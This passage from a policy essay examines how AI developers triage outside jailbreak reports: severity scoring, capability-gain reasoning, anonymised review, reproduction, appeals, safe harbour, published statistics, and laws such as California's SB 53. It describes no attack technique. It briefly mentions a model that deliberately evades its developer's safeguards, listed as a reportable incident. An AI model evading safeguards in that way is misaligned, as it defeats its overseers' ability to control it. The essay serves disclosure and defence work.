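Adding the scores can also produce strange rankings. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers very little could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, difficult and fairly narrow one that produces expert-level attacks could score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. A reviewer can raise the second rating, but the draft includes no way to lower the first.

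Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It announced no response times for the lower levels, where a biased reviewer would be most likely to put an outsider's report.

### "Other models can do it too"

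Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before that would have helped attackers a great deal. Today it would score zero because, as IT Brief New Zealand explains, scanners and existing models can already find the flaw. By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would be rated Informational if Anthropic's tests were right.

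The objection is that ratings will fall as all models improve, even if the harm an attacker can do stays the same or grows. Suppose the same jailbreak gets five developers' models to help with a dangerous task. Each developer can rate the jailbreak zero because the other four models give the same help. None of them has a reason to fix it, although attackers would lose that help if all five did.

The order of release also affects the rating. If the five models came out one after another, a jailbreak in the first might be rated High and one in the last Informational, even though the two models behave identically. A developer could also lower the rating of a jailbreak in its newest model by pointing to weaknesses in its older ones. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon dispute were its own.

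Anthropic has a good answer for finding software flaws. Defenders need models that can do this so they can fix the flaws, and blocking one model does little to stop an attacker who can use another. The answer is weaker for tasks with little defensive use. Anthropic intends Fable 5's safeguards to block all requests to develop ransomware, even if other models would comply. Yet if a jailbreak made Fable 5 write ransomware no better than a rival model's, the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain. The scale would then class it as Informational, even though it defeated a safeguard that Anthropic considers essential.

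The problem would be worse if developers copied the scale for biological weapons, because the public can't install a patch against a disease. Developers could reduce the problem by comparing a jailbroken model only with other models whose safeguards are working. They could also record two ratings, one for what the jailbreak adds to existing tools and one for the total harm it allows. A low first rating and a high second one would mean that the jailbreak needed a joint fix from the industry.

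Anthropic's open reporting programme for Fable 5 makes such cooperation easier by letting researchers tell other affected developers about a jailbreak they have reported, which the agreements for the biology bounties don't clearly allow. The programme covers only cyber jailbreaks in one model, and Anthropic still grades the reports itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the company to open a similar channel for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Publishing the score on each criterion for every resolved report, including rejected ones, would be a useful next step.

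### Hiding the reporter's identity

Reviewers still have to use judgement when they apply a severity scale, but the sender's identity can't bias them if they don't know it. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports. Anonymity alone isn't enough, because the reviewer still knows that the report came through the outsiders' channel. Employees would have to use the same form, as Project Zero does when it reports flaws to Google, and someone outside the review team would have to remove names and pass on the reviewers' questions.

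The developer should hide the sender's name only after its engineers have reproduced the flaw. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 60% of internal reports and 5% of outside ones are valid, and that a queue holds 100 internal reports and 1,000 outside ones. Then 110 of the 1,100 are valid. Without names, a reviewer should give any report that passes a first reading about a 53% chance of being valid. With names, the reviewer should give an internal report a 94% chance and an outside one 34%, so hiding the names at this stage loses useful information. Once an engineer has reproduced the flaw, the reviewer can be about 96% sure the report is valid without knowing who sent it. The sender's record can therefore help to decide which reports to read first, but the reviewer doesn't need it to rate severity.

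Studies of advice-taking suggest that this could help, since people gave more weight to an advisor whom the experimenter had described as good. Experiments with website warnings suggest that the benefit might be small. A developer could find out by hiding the sender's name on a random half of its outside reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share rated High, it would need roughly 300 reports in each half. A large company could collect that many, but perhaps not from jailbreak reports alone.

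Even with the reporter's name hidden, a reviewer may recognise a well-known researcher's style or a technique already discussed online. Scoring discoverability on the CJS scale also requires knowing whether the reporter will keep the technique secret, so a colleague who knows the reporter's identity would have to score it separately.

### Reproducing a flaw before rejecting it

Companies usually expect reporters to show how to reproduce a problem. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, pays nothing for a report that lacks enough detail to reproduce the issue. A stricter process would also require the company to follow a report's instructions, if they are complete, before rejecting it. This would prevent a reviewer from rejecting a good finding on a first impression.

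For jailbreaks, the company would also have to make enough attempts. A reviewer who tries a jailbreak five times can easily miss one that works 10% of the time. A jailbreak with that success rate has only about a 1% chance of failing 44 times in a row, so after 44 failures the reviewer can fairly reject the claim.

The cost of checking reports is easy to justify for serious subjects. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards. At that price, it would be worth spending up to $2,500 to check each report even if only 5% were valid. Requiring checks on every report, however trivial or vague, would overwhelm a volunteer project like curl.

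Reproducing the finding is the most clearly justified of these remedies, because it replaces a guess about the sender with direct evidence. But it doesn't help when the rules exclude a report, since a reviewer can reproduce a jailbreak and still close the report as out of scope. It also works poorly for tests of dangerous capabilities, which may take experts several weeks to repeat. For those, a developer could ask the researcher for transcripts and repeat only a random sample of the tasks.

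### Reasons, appeals and safe harbour

A developer that explains each rejection lets the researcher correct misunderstandings. Rehberger's complaint about Claude's data leak concerned a misreading of the rules, which a second reviewer could have corrected without publicity. The curl project already explains every rejection, and people who dispute its decisions about vulnerabilities can appeal to MITRE.

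Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar for jailbreaks. An independent expert would assess disputed reports using the developer's published criteria. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and its public statistics would have to include how often it did so. This would make it embarrassing to underrate findings regularly, but the result would depend heavily on who chose the expert. Anthropic's choice of Moussouris to review Amazon's report did little to persuade the government.

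Appeals could also take a lot of time. If 950 of 1,000 reports are invalid and half of those senders appeal, the expert has to review 475 invalid reports. A developer could limit appeals to reports that include a working demonstration, which would exclude few people with a good case.

Safe harbour works earlier, by encouraging people to report. Longpre and Appel recommend that companies promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless they have evidence that the researcher broke their testing rules. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets explain that HackerOne also supports legal protection for AI researchers. However, HackerOne runs bounty programmes and would gain customers if more companies opened them.

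A company's promise of safe harbour can't bind prosecutors or other companies. Possessing child sexual abuse material may be illegal even as evidence of a flaw, so FLARE-AI directs people who find it to the authorities instead of accepting it. Safe harbour also doesn't change how reviewers treat reports. It might lead to more neglect if it brought in many more reports and the company hired nobody to read them.

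### Published response times

Statistics could reveal a bias that no single researcher can see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would publish how often jailbreaks occurred in each model, how severe they were and how long developers took to fix them. These figures would show which developers are slow, but not whether outsiders wait longer than employees for a fix. To show that, companies would have to publish the same figures separately for internal and outside findings, along with how many of each they rejected.

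Companies could also improve their numbers without improving their work. Suppose one developer investigates all of its reports and usually replies in three days, while another rejects 90% of its reports within an hour. The second has the better response time. Staff at organisations with quotas for acting on suggestions have likewise picked the easiest suggestions. An auditor could guard against this by retesting a sample of rejected reports.

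Published grades already put some pressure on developers. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, partly because they make little use of outside input. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Because a panel of experts awarded them, these grades depend more on opinion than response times would and are easier for a company to dispute.

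### What laws and pledges require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office. A report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

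Developers owe these duties to the state, so they can meet them without answering the researcher. The duties also cover few of the findings outsiders usually report. Incidents under the law include tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control that leads to injury, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. If a researcher shows that a jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, but no harm has occurred, the finding would probably not count as an incident.

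The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a chapter on safety and security by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can comply another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, gain access to their models and order recalls.

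Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The requirement helps evaluators whom a developer appoints, but it doesn't give uninvited researchers a right to a reply. HackerOne recommended disclosure programmes and bug bounties while experts were drafting the code, and its article *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that many of its recommendations influenced the final text. However, a company that opens such a programme can still leave reports unanswered.

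AI developers' commitments to the US federal government are voluntary. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The team and the committee are to make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements.

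In December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the accord's four layers requires the companies to answer outside reports. An auditor could still make a difference by asking to see the reports that a company had rejected or never answered, if the company allowed it.

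The government's arrangements may be hard for outsiders to use. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models that supports his executive order of 2 June. Anthropic has promised to join a software-vulnerability clearinghouse created under the same order, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. This would help the government learn of an outsider's finding, but only after Anthropic had judged it significant.

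The law could require developers to send a reply from a person within a week to any report that contains a working demonstration of serious harm. SpaceXAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper would not have met that standard. Requiring developers to answer every report would be a mistake while so many reports are invalid.

The table matches each process to the point where a finding can lose weight.

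| Process | Loss it addresses | Use so far | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disclosure deadlines | Silence, careless rejection, slow fixes | Long established for software, risky for jailbreaks | Fairly strong for software, from before-and-after records |
| Triage by an outside body | No channel, silence, low ratings | Established for software, FLARE-AI at the demonstration stage, AI clearinghouse proposed | Moderate for software, little for AI |
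| Shared severity scale | Low ratings | Early draft for cyber jailbreaks | Weak, since users of CVSS often disagree |
| Hiding the reporter's identity | Low ratings | Suggested here for confirmed flaws | Indirect, from experiments on advice |
| Reproduction before rejection | Rejection on a first impression | Companies commonly require reporters to supply the steps | Strong in logic, with little direct measurement |
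| Reasons and appeals | Mistaken rejections, scope errors, low ratings | In use for software, independent appeals proposed for jailbreaks | Weak, mostly from individual cases |
| Safe harbour | Findings that researchers never send | Common in policies that mention AI, but may not cover jailbreaks | Weak, mostly from researchers' accounts |
| Published response times | Silence and slow fixes | Partly available for software, proposed for jailbreaks | Weak, and companies can manipulate the figures |
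| Outside auditors | Any of these, if auditors see rejected reports | Promised by six companies by the end of 2026 | None yet under the accord |
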